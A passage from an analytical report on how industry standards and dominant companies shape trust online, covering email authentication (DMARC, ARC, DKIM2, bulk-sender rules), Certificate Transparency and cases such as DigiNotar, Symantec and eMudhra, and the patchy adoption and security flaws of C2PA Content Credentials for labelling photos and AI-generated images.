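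Some people suspected a commercial motive, because Yahoo ran its own mailing-list service, Yahoo Groups. Grooten (2014), in *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, thought it more likely that Yahoo put stopping severe abuse of its domain ahead of protecting mailing lists because too few people used them. Levine understood that criminals were emailing Yahoo users from outside Yahoo while posing as its administrators. Grooten's explanation seems better, since the policy also hurt Yahoo's own users, who could no longer post reliably to lists elsewhere. Still, Yahoo could solve its problem in a way that harmed list operators, who had no say in the decision.

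On the mailing list of NANOG, a group of network operators, one participant defended DMARC as mature technology and said that Yahoo had made an informed choice. Another, who ran a few dozen lists, doubted that anyone could call DMARC simple and well understood after it had broken so many of those lists. Both had a point, since engineers had argued about the conflict with mailing lists for some time and Yahoo went ahead with DMARC anyway.

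Herr and Levine report that all mailing-list software has since adopted workarounds, usually by replacing the author's address in the From line with one at the list's own domain. This lets the message pass DMARC, but it removes the author's address, which DMARC was meant to protect.

The 2026 standard advises domains whose users might post to mailing lists not to publish a "reject" policy, and it forbids receivers to reject a message because of that policy alone. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail and that their own advice is unlikely to change this.

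### ARC and the problem of trusting the forwarder

Engineers also tried to repair the damage with ARC (Authenticated Received Chain). Before a mailing list or other forwarder changes a message, it records whether the message passed authentication on arrival, then signs that record and sends it on with the message. Each later forwarder adds its own signed record, so the final provider can read the earlier authentication results.

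A fraudster can still forge a message from the bank, claim that the bank's signature was valid on arrival, and correctly sign that claim. The final provider also cannot see what a forwarder changed, because ARC does not record it. The provider therefore needs to know which forwarders to trust, and their number is vast and changing.

*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that nobody managed to build a reputation system on that scale. Providers that used ARC to repair DMARC had to keep lists of approved forwarders instead, although DMARC itself needs no such list. These lists helped a few known partners but did little for a church with its own server. ARC worked best inside a single organisation, where trust between servers was already established.

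Adams and Levine want the IETF to label ARC "Historic" and discourage new use. In the working group's 2026 charter, the IETF wrote that ARC has had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact". Seth Blank (2026), who chaired the group and had co-edited ARC's specification, at first disagreed. Blank cited evidence of strong adoption and argued that ARC should stay until a successor could replace it, but became more comfortable with retiring it sooner after hearing from other engineers. The charter called for requesting approval in November 2026, but the group's mail archive (2026) shows members still debating in late July whether they had a consensus.

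The proposed successor requires less trust in the forwarder. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes that each forwarder attach instructions for undoing its changes. If a list adds a footer, the final provider can remove it and check the author's signature against the original text. If the forwarder lied about the original, the signature would not match. The provider would know exactly what the forwarder had added, but it would still have to judge that material, which could include a malicious link.

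DKIM2 also deals with replay, in which a spammer obtains one validly signed message and resends it to huge numbers of people. Each signature would cover the address the message was going to, so receiving systems could detect a copy sent elsewhere. The three authors work for Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, which compete for mailbox users. Their latest draft is dated November 1, 2026, and mail operators would still have to install new software to use DKIM2.

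### The bulk-sender rules

Google and Yahoo changed the incentives in February 2024 by introducing similar requirements for companies that send mail in bulk. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* applies the strictest ones to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts mail from the same primary domain together, so 2,500 messages from a company's main domain and 2,500 from its promotions subdomain reach the threshold. Google permanently classifies any sender that reaches it once as a bulk sender.

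Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the From line, and publish a DMARC policy. They must also offer one-click unsubscribe in marketing mail and keep user complaints below 0.3%. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require only SPF or DKIM from smaller senders.

The required DMARC policy can be "none", so a sender can comply without asking providers to block forgeries of its domain. Google can still act against bulk mail that fails alignment, whatever policy the domain has published.

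Google introduced the penalties gradually. In February 2024 it began returning temporary errors for a share of the failing messages, according to Valimail's *Navigating the New Gmail Sender Landscape*. In November 2025 it stepped up enforcement with both temporary and permanent rejections. It also expects to eventually require alignment with both SPF and DKIM.

Microsoft followed on May 5, 2025, with rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* requires SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and says that failing mail will go to the junk folder and may be rejected if the sender does not fix the problem. *Microsoft announces new email requirements for bulk senders*, by Red Sift, which sells DMARC services, reports that Microsoft had switched from junking failing mail to rejecting it. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515"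 in Outlook.com* also describes rejection, so senders should probably expect it.

Google reported that the number of unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users fell by 65% in 2024. This figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from honest senders setting up authentication and how much came from spammers giving up or changing tactics. It also doesn't mean that fraud fell by the same amount, because fraudsters can authenticate their own domains.

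The IETF published the revised DMARC standard on May 20, 2026, together with two documents on reporting (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). This put DMARC on the IETF's formal standards track for the first time, as a Proposed Standard. Google had already been penalising bulk senders under its rules for more than two years.

### Cooperation or power?

Cooperation produced DMARC but did not get most senders to use it. Levine reports that Gmail, Microsoft's mail services, Comcast and Yahoo had all implemented it by April 2014. From then on, a sender that set it up could expect several of the largest providers to check its mail. The adoption threshold therefore cannot explain much of the delay over the next decade, at least for companies writing to ordinary consumers. In 2024 Google and Yahoo increased the penalty for not using DMARC, and no company that depends on email can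 easily do without its Gmail customers.

The US government had already shown that compulsion could work well. In 2017 it ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC within a year and to move to a DMARC policy of "reject". *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among them rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, and later to more than 99%. Agencies have to obey such an order and private companies do not, so these figures are a poor guide to what a mailbox provider's rules would achieve. The order was also stricter than Google's rules, which accept a policy of "none".

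Still, the large providers' requirements would have cost senders much more without the earlier cooperation. Suppose setting up one authentication system costs a sender 2, as joining did in the toy example. If Google, Yahoo and Microsoft had each required a different system, the sender would have paid 6. Because they shared a standard, the sender could do most of the work once.

Google's rules also show little sign of favouring its own customers. Companies that use Google Workspace, its paid email service for organisations, must meet the same requirements when they write to personal Gmail accounts. Google exempts mail sent to Workspace accounts, but the exemption applies whichever email service the sender uses.

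Such rules are often criticised for burdening small senders, who have no mail specialist and no influence over Google. A local charity that sends one appeal to 5,000 Gmail users permanently becomes a bulk sender, and Google will not help a bulk sender with delivery problems until it meets all the requirements. Defenders can reply that most small organisations never come near the threshold, that publishing the records costs little, and that an email host can often do the work. Google also provides error codes and a compliance dashboard, and does not require alignment for forwarded or mailing-list messages.

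The reply is convincing for a small business that writes directly to its customers. It is weaker for independent list operators and forwarders, who may meet every requirement and still lose mail because of a policy someone else published. Google's exemption for list mail helps them only at Gmail, and Google can change its terms without their consent. The companies that may come to decide which AI agents can use websites raise similar worries. In email, an open standard at least lets a small sender see what it must prove and lets other providers check the same proof.

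## Web certificates: how browser makers made rival issuers publish their records

Browser makers have much the same power over the companies that issue website certificates as Google and Yahoo have over bulk email senders, because few sites will buy a certificate that makes Chrome or Safari show a warning. Since 2018, they have used that power to make competing issuers record nearly every new web certificate in public logs, where customers, researchers and other issuers can look for mistakes.

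### Why one careless issuer endangers every site

When someone visits bank.example, the bank's server sends its certificate and the browser checks three things:

1. The certificate names bank.example and has not expired.
2. A chain of signatures leads from the certificate to a root, an issuer's top-level key, on the browser's trust list.
3. The server holds the private key that matches the public key in the certificate.

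None of this shows whether the bank chose that issuer. Any issuer on the list can issue a certificate for any site, so a bank that buys from a careful issuer is still exposed to failures at all the others. If a list held 100 issuers and each had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 63%.

The original design dates from the mid-1990s. It relied on issuers not to issue fraudulent certificates and on browsers to honour the withdrawal of bad ones (Zeltser, 2026, *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*). In practice, browsers treated withdrawals as advisory. Issuers' signed certificates were also not publicly recorded, so a bank had no reliable way to learn that a stranger held a certificate in its name.

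### The break-in at DigiNotar

In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer whose customers included government services. The intruder produced the first false certificate on July 10, and investigators found 531 in all, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. One covered google.com and its subdomains. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the breach, found that attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. The attackers could probably read those users' email and collect their passwords.

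DigiNotar revoked some of the certificates but kept the break-in secret. Bits of Freedom (2011), a Dutch digital rights group, reports that the company acknowledged it only after someone in Iran posted on a forum about a warning they got when trying to log in to Gmail. By then, seven weeks had passed since the first false certificate was issued. Chrome could show the warning because it had a built-in list of the issuers Google used, a protection most sites lacked.

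Nobody could trace all the false certificates, so browsers had to reject everything DigiNotar had issued, as De Tomas Colatin explains in *DigiNotar (2011)*. The company was bankrupt by the end of September.

### Public logs and signed receipts

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can add certificates to a log, but nobody should be able to remove them. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends a draft of it to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry within a set time. The issuer puts the receipts in the final certificate, and the browser rejects the certificate if they are missing. Chrome requires receipts from at least two different log operators.

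Domain owners can then watch the logs for unexpected certificates, as *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) proposed. Under these rules, browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's certificate for google.com unless it was logged, in which case Google could have spotted it within about a day.

The logs would be of little use if their operators could secretly edit them. A hash tree makes editing detectable. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. Finally it hashes ab and cd together to get the root hash, which it signs and publishes.

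To check that C is in the log, you need only d and ab from the operator. You hash C to get c, combine c with d to get cd, and combine ab with cd. If the result matches the published root hash, C is in the log, because nobody knows how to find a different certificate that would give the same result. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes.

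The tree also lets anyone check that the operator has only added entries. If four more certificates arrive, the new root hash combines the old one with a hash of the new group. Anyone who kept the old root hash can ask for the new group's hash, combine the two and compare the result with the new root hash. If the operator had deleted C and rebuilt the tree, the result would not match the new root hash.

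An operator could still show one tree to the bank and another to everyone else. Laurie notes that people can detect this by comparing the root hashes they received. The browser does not wait for any of these proofs before it loads a page, so a dishonest operator might deceive it for a while. But if the operator issues a signed receipt and never adds the certificate, the receipt is evidence against the operator.

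### Symantec's certificates

Chrome first required receipts in 2015, and only for extended validation certificates, for which the issuer also checks the company behind the site. That year Google discovered that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had issued such a certificate for google.com without a request from Google, according to HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017). Symantec said the certificate was a test. Google then made Symantec log all its new certificates from June 2016, nearly two years before it required the same of all issuers.

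A further investigation began with 127 improper certificates, and Google eventually put the number at 30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates*. In March 2017 Google proposed to shorten the life of new Symantec certificates and phase out trust in the existing ones. Symantec "strongly" objected and maintained that the correct number was 127, CircleID (2017) reports. The gap probably reflects different ways of counting. Symantec had let outside partners approve certificates with too little supervision, as even 127 improper certificates showed, and Google no longer accepted the partners' checks as proof that a certificate was sound.

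The two sides settled on a timetable that July. Under Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome 66 would reject certificates issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70, released in October 2018, would reject the rest. Mozilla and Apple also stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, before the plan took effect, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017).

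Meanwhile, Chrome applied the logging rule to all certificates issued after April 30, 2018, and Apple to those issued after October 15 of that year. Firefox followed in 2025.

### eMudhra's single-byte keys

Browser makers still remove issuers. In May 2025, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary because Google had lost confidence in their reliability. More alarmingly, a researcher found in October 2026 that anyone could work out eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian issuer.

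Eight eMudhra private keys should each have been a random number 384 bits long. In all eight, every byte but the last was zero, which left at most 255 possibilities. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered them all on a laptop in less than a second and found that one was the number 4. Six of the keys could sign website certificates, so anyone who did the same could have impersonated any site to software that trusted eMudhra.

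The researcher proved this by signing the message "We have a problem here" with each key and sending it to the browser makers on October 17. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the keys in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same evening, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). On October 22, eMudhra (2026) announced it would leave the global web certificate business.

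The keys came from one branch of eMudhra's business, and Chrome and Mozilla removed the root above them. Another eMudhra root remained on the list. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the Chrome Root Program (2026) said eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the known keys. Chrome therefore would reject certificates under the removed root if their earliest log receipt was later than November 16. Mozilla adopted the same cut-off, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). Older certificates kept working, so eMudhra's customers had time to move. Because somebody else's log signs the receipt, an issuer cannot avoid such a cut-off by backdating a certificate.

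The logs helped limit the alarm, because they contained no website certificates signed with the weak keys. Any forged certificate would therefore have lacked receipts, and Chrome would have rejected it by default. But Helme points out that most other software, including common programming tools and update installers, checks neither the logs nor whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. Those programs stayed exposed until somebody updated their trust lists.

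Nobody reported the flaw for about a year and a half, even though the records were public. The certificates containing the matching public keys were available from April 2025, and Sectigo, a competing issuer, vouched for all eight that May. The certificates passed every routine check, and apparently nobody thought to test whether the private key was a tiny number.

### Why issuers complied

Issuers had good commercial reasons to dislike the logs. Each entry shows who issued a certificate and for which site, so a competitor can compile a list of an issuer's customers and mistakes. But once Chrome required receipts, an unlogged certificate was almost impossible to sell. Issuers therefore could not profit by waiting for others to join, and the adoption threshold in the toy example no longer mattered.

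This was possible because there were few major browser makers, and they did not all have to act together. An online shop would lose customers if Chrome warned them about its certificate, even if every other browser accepted it, so one large browser maker can force an issuer to comply. The browser makers also had little reason to protect a bad issuer because they do not depend on certificate fees, unlike phone carriers, which earn money from the callers they vouch for.

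Removal from a trust list is a severe penalty because it takes away the issuer's whole product. The phone industry's Governance Authority has seldom used its equivalent penalty, while DigiNotar, Symantec and eMudhra all lost or gave up their web certificate businesses. Large issuers still take longer to remove. DigiNotar was gone within weeks of its exposure, but Chrome took about 19 months to remove Symantec after first proposing to, because a sudden removal would have broken a large part of the web. Shorter certificate lifetimes should make large issuers easier to remove, because customers will have to replace their certificates often anyway. The maximum lifetime will fall to 47 days in March 2029 (Ristić, 2026, *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*).

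Public evidence makes such a penalty easier to defend, because an issuer cannot deny a certificate that bears its signature. Public evidence also helps when no issuer is at fault. In autumn 2026, attackers took over parts of the domain registries for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa and obtained certificates for several Google domains. The issuers appear to have followed the rules. *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes how Google engineers searched the logs for certificates the attackers had obtained for other organisations, then blocked those too.

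### The power of the browser makers

Chrome's policy requires an issuer to bring users more value than risk, which leaves Google a lot of discretion. Google also sets rules that change how issuers operate. From September 2027 Chrome will accept no more than two active web roots from each issuer, and DigiCert is moving its customers to new roots to comply.

Google has a possible conflict of interest because it runs its own issuer, Google Trust Services, which it announced two months before it proposed to penalise Symantec. There is little sign that this motivated the penalty. The new issuer then served mainly Google's own sites, and Symantec's business went to DigiCert. In eMudhra's case, Mozilla reached much the same decisions as Google, and anyone could test the weak keys. Still, an issuer that thinks Chrome has treated it unfairly has no independent body to appeal to, and persuading the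 other browser makers would not bring its customers back.

Log checks can also take some control away from ordinary users. Android 17 turned on these checks, which interfere with certificates that people create to inspect what their phones send, according to HTTP Toolkit's *Android 17 enables certificate transparency, and breaks custom CAs* (2026). HTTP Toolkit makes software for this kind of inspection.

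### Exposed names and a few log operators

A company that gets a certificate for merger-with-acme.example may reveal its plans early through the public logs. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* offers 6.8 billion distinct host names from the logs, and attackers can use such a service to find forgotten servers. An earlier draft of the standard's second version, edited by Laurie, had a section on hiding private parts of a name, but the published version omitted it. Hiding names would also have made it harder for domain owners to spot false certificates. A company can instead get a wildcard certificate for *.example.com, which keeps individual names out of the logs but makes many servers depend on one certificate.

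ctlogs.dev counts 84 active logs holding, together with older ones, 30.1 billion certificates. The number of operators is much smaller, because each usually splits its log into slices covering six months or a year. Most issuers use logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, according to the *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026). GoDaddy, for example, relies partly on logs run by DigiCert, its competitor. Issuers can accept this because the hash tree lets them check a rival's log without trusting the rival. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates free of charge, is the only issuer that spreads its entries evenly across the available logs.

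A rival's log can still fail or close. In August 2026 the log Tuscolo2026h2 rejected most submissions for half an hour but lost none that it had accepted, according to *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026). An issuer that used several logs could have sent its certificates to another one. In June, DigiCert planned to shut down some old logs so soon that people trying to copy them could not finish in time. Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, agreed to delay some of the closures and allow faster downloads.

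Operators have little direct reason to keep paying for logs that everyone else uses for free. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* reports that Let's Encrypt put the annual cost of its older logs at close to seven figures. MerkleMap, which runs a search service for the logs, thinks the databases should cost no more than $200,000 a year and has refused to support the cheaper design that Let's Encrypt adopted. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt tested this design for a year and found it more efficient and easier to run at large scale. If other operators get similar results, more organisations may be able to afford a log.

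Browser makers also plan to combine the certificate and its log entry in a single format called Merkle Tree Certificates. Ristić reports that Google aims to have them in production by the end of 2027.

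## Content Credentials: signed metadata that platforms drop or ignore

Content Credentials rely on the same kind of certificates as secure websites, but no company with Chrome's reach refuses to show a picture that lacks Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) announced in February that thousands of companies and organisations were implementing the standard and contributing to it. By July, a crawl of news sites by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, had found Content Credentials on only 15 of 6,845 images, four of which came from IPTC's own website (IPTC, *C2PA content credentials*). OpenAI signed six of the 15, more than any other signer, and no camera maker signed any.

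### One photograph from camera to viewer

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials, the camera records statements called assertions. These include a hash of the picture and may include the camera's model and location. The camera lists the assertions in a claim, signs the claim with its private key and embeds everything in the image file. C2PA (2026) calls this package a manifest in its technical specification. Software called a validator checks the signature and the hash. The hash will not match if somebody has changed the pixels or moved the manifest to another picture.

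An editor at the newspaper then crops and brightens the picture. Those changes also break the match with the camera's hash, so the editing software writes and signs a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the edits. It keeps the camera's manifest in the file as an ingredient, C2PA's term for an earlier work used in the current one. A reader can inspect both manifests but needs the uncropped original to recompute the camera's hash. Without it, according to C2PA's *FAQs*, the reader can confirm only that the software checked the ingredient when it made the edit.

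The newspaper posts the picture on a social platform, which shrinks and re-encodes it, so the newspaper's hash no longer matches either. The platform could check the record and sign a third manifest that lists its own changes. It could also show a label and then discard the record, or discard the record without reading it.

### Whose signatures count

Since version 2.0 of the standard, published in January 2024, the signer has been a camera or a program, not a person. Version 2.0 also introduced an official trust list, but validators kept using an interim one, which C2PA (2025) describes as unofficial and internally maintained. C2PA froze the interim list on January 1, 2026. Validators may still use it but don't have to, so two correctly working validators can give different results for an older file.

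To get a certificate under the official list, a product must pass C2PA's conformance programme, which started in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The Initiative, led by Adobe, promotes the standard. Each certificate states an assurance level, which reflects how much scrutiny the product passed.

The competitors on C2PA's steering committee jointly oversee the official list and could in principle use it to keep newcomers out. For now the terms look open, since C2PA charges no licence fee and a company can use the standard without joining. But the company still needs approval and a certificate from a listed issuer before validators will fully trust what it signs.

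### Cameras and phones that leave pictures unsigned

Many pictures never get a manifest. Leica and Nikon began adding support for Content Credentials in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, from the photography site PetaPixel. When the software company Digimarc released a browser extension in May 2025 that displays Content Credentials, PetaPixel tried it for two weeks and found it mostly useless because hardly any photos online had them.

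PetaPixel had also asked every camera manufacturer why it was hesitant. Many were waiting for news publications to adopt the system, while publications were waiting for more cameras to support it. This is the adoption threshold from the toy example. Rivalry has little to do with it, because camera makers don't compete with publications and each side would gain if the other adopted the system.

Phones matter more than cameras because they take far more pictures. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, brought the technology to millions of people, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. But companies that wanted to cooperate still had trouble reading each other's files. In September 2025, Adobe's Lightroom and Photoshop could not handle the Pixel 10's manifests because of a version mismatch, although Adobe is one of the standard's main backers.

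Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones add Content Credentials only to pictures edited with AI, so ordinary photos get no record. PetaPixel called this backward, arguing that it is much easier to prove a photo real than to prove one fake. If every genuine photo had a signature, people could distrust any photo without one, so it would no longer matter whether forgers removed their labels.

Distrusting every unsigned picture is a sound long-term aim, but it would be a bad rule for viewers today. At the rate IPTC found, a reader who followed it would reject about 998 of every 1,000 images on news sites. Samsung's approach lets honest users disclose AI edits, but it doesn't help a photographer show that a picture is real, and anyone who wants to deceive can strip the record.

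### What uploading removes

A social platform will probably remove a manifest that has survived editing. In The Washington Post's test, even YouTube stripped OpenAI's manifest, although it showed a notice. If a platform reads a manifest but doesn't preserve it, the information is lost once somebody downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere.

Platforms have reasons to strip metadata besides the trouble of changing their software. Stripping protects users who don't realise that a photo can contain the coordinates of their home, and it saves storage. The software engineer Sean Goedecke estimates that a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. C2PA considers the increase negligible for most files. That is true for a single photographer, but at 100 kilobytes each, a billion uploads would add 100 terabytes, not counting any copies the platform makes.

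One remedy is to recover a lost manifest. The signer stores a copy in a database and either adds an invisible watermark to the picture or computes a fingerprint from its visible features. A validator can use the watermark or fingerprint to look up the manifest. Guidance from the NSA (2025) and allied security agencies calls the combination Durable Content Credentials. OpenAI now pairs its manifests with Google's SynthID watermark.

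The Post used a video from only one generator, so its test could not show whether the platforms strip metadata from every company's videos or only from a rival's.

### Three generators on five platforms

Indicator used images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI in its March 2026 audit. IPTC used the results to work out which kinds of metadata each platform seemed to read.

| Platform | Share labelled | Labelled | Missed |
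|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from OpenAI and Google | Meta AI |
| Pinterest | 67% | Everything from OpenAI; Meta AI | Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI | Meta AI images |
| TikTok | About a third | Some other items | Meta AI images |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some Meta AI images | The other 90 images |

All three generators mark their images as AI-made with the same IPTC code. OpenAI and Google put the code inside a signed C2PA manifest, but use different versions of the standard. Meta puts it in an ordinary, unsigned metadata field. LinkedIn checks only the manifest, so it missed Meta's images. Pinterest checks both places but cannot interpret Google's more complex manifests. Each platform therefore recognises two of the three generators, which roughly matches its score of 67%.

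These failures correlate more with file format than with commercial interest. YouTube, which Google owns, labelled every item from OpenAI. If each generator supplied a third of the items and YouTube missed all of Meta's, its overall score means it labelled only about half of Google's. The upload device also affected whether an item was labelled, which suggests software faults.

Instagram's behaviour is closer to what we would expect from rivalry. Its owner, Meta, helps to steer C2PA, but Instagram seems to ignore C2PA manifests and read only the field that Meta's own generator fills in. However, an AI label may not benefit Meta. If viewers think less of a picture once they know AI made it, a company that wanted to hurt its rivals would label their pictures and not its own, but Instagram did the opposite. The field also isn't private to Meta, since Pinterest reads it too.

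Neglect seems a better explanation, because the companies also handle provenance poorly for their own content. In its October 2025 audit, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator later tested the detectors that AI companies offer for their own output. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that only one detector recognised all the images from its parent company's generator. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

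IPTC recommends that every generator put the code in both places, which is sensible advice even though it would also help IPTC's own field spread. Following it would be an easy way to test the rivalry explanation further. If Google and OpenAI did so and Instagram still labelled only Meta's pictures, rivalry would look much more likely. However, anyone can edit the ordinary field without leaving a trace, so it works for labelling pictures from people who don't mind the label but can't prove where a picture came from.

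### Records that platforms read but do not show

A platform may also read a manifest correctly but not show the result to users. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. As one of the standard's chief advocates, Parsons had little reason to exaggerate this problem. Other companies put the information where few people will look. In July 2026, Google said it would disclose when advertisers had used AI to create or modify an ad, but according to Indicator, users have to open a three-dot menu to see the disclosure.

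An outside auditor who finds a label missing cannot easily tell whether the platform lost the record, failed to read it or decided not to display it. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, asked companies to specify the technical obstacles they face, so that others could help and companies could not use complexity as an excuse. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the October findings, but gave only background comments that labelling is still a work in progress.

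There has been some progress. In October, Pinterest led with 55%, and TikTok labelled only items from its own in-app tool. By March, Google was also attaching manifests more consistently. Older figures are harder to compare. The research group AI Forensics looked at AI pictures in 2025 search results and found labels on about half of them on TikTok and 23% on Instagram, but the Instagram sample had only 13 posts. Many of those pictures may have come from generators that attach no metadata, so a missing label was not necessarily the platform's fault.

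TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, but Meta's record suggests that membership alone will not change much. Instagram has introduced an optional tag for creators who use AI, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*. The tag depends on creators to disclose their AI use, though Instagram could read the same information from a generator's manifest without their help.

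### Flaws in the standard

Platforms could reasonably hesitate if the records were unreliable. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, modelling them mathematically and searching for ways an attacker could defeat them. They also tested validators and reviewed the conformance programme. They concluded that the standard does not meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

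C2PA makes only two security promises: validators can detect changes to the signed claims and to the protected part of the file. The researchers added three goals that they consider essential. The signer and the validator should agree on the time of signing, different validators should reach the same verdict, and the protection should cover the whole file. Failing to meet one of these three goals is a design weakness, but it doesn't break either of C2PA's promises.

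C2PA's most serious flaw, which affects all five goals, is that it does not require validators to check whether a certificate is still good or its issuer has revoked it. After a photographer showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, another approved validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. By contrast, browser makers had blocked eMudhra's weak keys on the web within days.

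C2PA made the check for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is for the validator to query a server about a particular certificate, which can reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that C2PA forbids downloading a full list of revoked certificates, which would reveal much less.

The researchers also found that an attacker can replace a trusted timestamp without a validator detecting the change. The signature may also leave parts of a file unprotected. They changed the location in a Pixel 10 Pro picture, and an approved validator displayed the false location. Signed files can stop validating even if nobody alters them. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

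The researchers say the conformance programme, the natural place to catch such problems, relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine how a product works or its source code. C2PA says it vets products against strict technical and security requirements. The application steps in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* fit the researchers' description better, since they call for evidence such as diagrams and documentation and mention no independent test.

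Nobody broke any cryptography in the Nikon case, because the camera itself signed the picture. C2PA generally says that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptography, which is infeasible, but that is true only of forging a signature without the key.

The researchers report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.3 also lets a signer state which version of the standard it used, though this is still optional. Validators had contradicted one another partly because that information was missing.

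These flaws are a good reason not to present a valid manifest as proof that a picture is genuine, but they do not explain why a platform would ignore manifests altogether when it labels AI content. Instagram relies on an unsigned field, which is easier to falsify than anything the researchers attacked.

### A valid record that contradicts the picture

A manifest can also mislead when every part of the system works as designed. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images and added an invisible watermark that identified them as AI-made. They signed some copies with a manifest that disclosed this and others with one that mentioned only a human edit. The public Content Credentials checking site described the same picture as AI-generated or human-edited, depending on its manifest. The site warned only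 that it did not recognise the researchers' home-made certificate, and a certificate from a listed issuer would have removed that warning.

Nemecek and colleagues proposed checking each image's manifest against its watermark and flagging any disagreement. They tested this on 3,500 images, 2,000 of which had contradictory signals. The set included copies they had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot. The joint check classified every image correctly.

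The perfect score depended heavily on the test conditions. The researchers used one unusually durable watermark from Meta's open-source collection, controlled both the signing and the detection, and did not test any platform's own systems. If an edit destroyed a weaker watermark, only the false manifest would remain, and the joint check would accept it.

They also say that the C2PA specification permits a signer to leave out AI involvement, but C2PA's implementation guidance limits this. It requires every standard manifest to state whether the software created the file or opened an existing one, and a program that creates content must state what kind of source it came from. So an AI generator that follows the guidance has to disclose that the content is AI-generated. But an editing program that opens an AI picture with no manifest may have no information about the picture's origin, and can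 truthfully record that somebody opened and cropped it without mentioning AI.

The researchers call the gap organisational rather than technical, since validators and watermark detectors already exist. For competing companies, that is the harder problem. Adobe, for example, would need each generator company's permission to use that company's watermark detector.

### Privacy and the right not to sign

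Some people have good reasons to keep provenance out of their photos and videos. A protester who films police violence may want viewers to believe the video but not want the police to learn who filmed it or from where. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by a research group, notes that manifests can include precise locations and details about creators, and that software can automatically pass this information to any system that supports the standard. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms acknowledges that malicious actors, perhaps including governments, could misuse the system, and that its use "may result in human rights violations".

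C2PA replies that identity is optional. Version 2.0 removed named people from the core standard, which no longer supports attributing content to individuals or organisations. A photographer who wants credit can attach a verified identity using a separate extension, described in CAWG's *Identity Assertion*. Creators are also supposed to control what their tools record, and an editor can later remove certain assertions, such as a location. The new manifest must then record what type of information was removed.

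This answers the claim that signing a picture means putting your name on it, but a time and place may still be enough to identify someone at a small protest. The World Privacy Forum adds that a product can override the standard's privacy guidance, that some assertions cannot be removed, and that removed information may still be accessible elsewhere.

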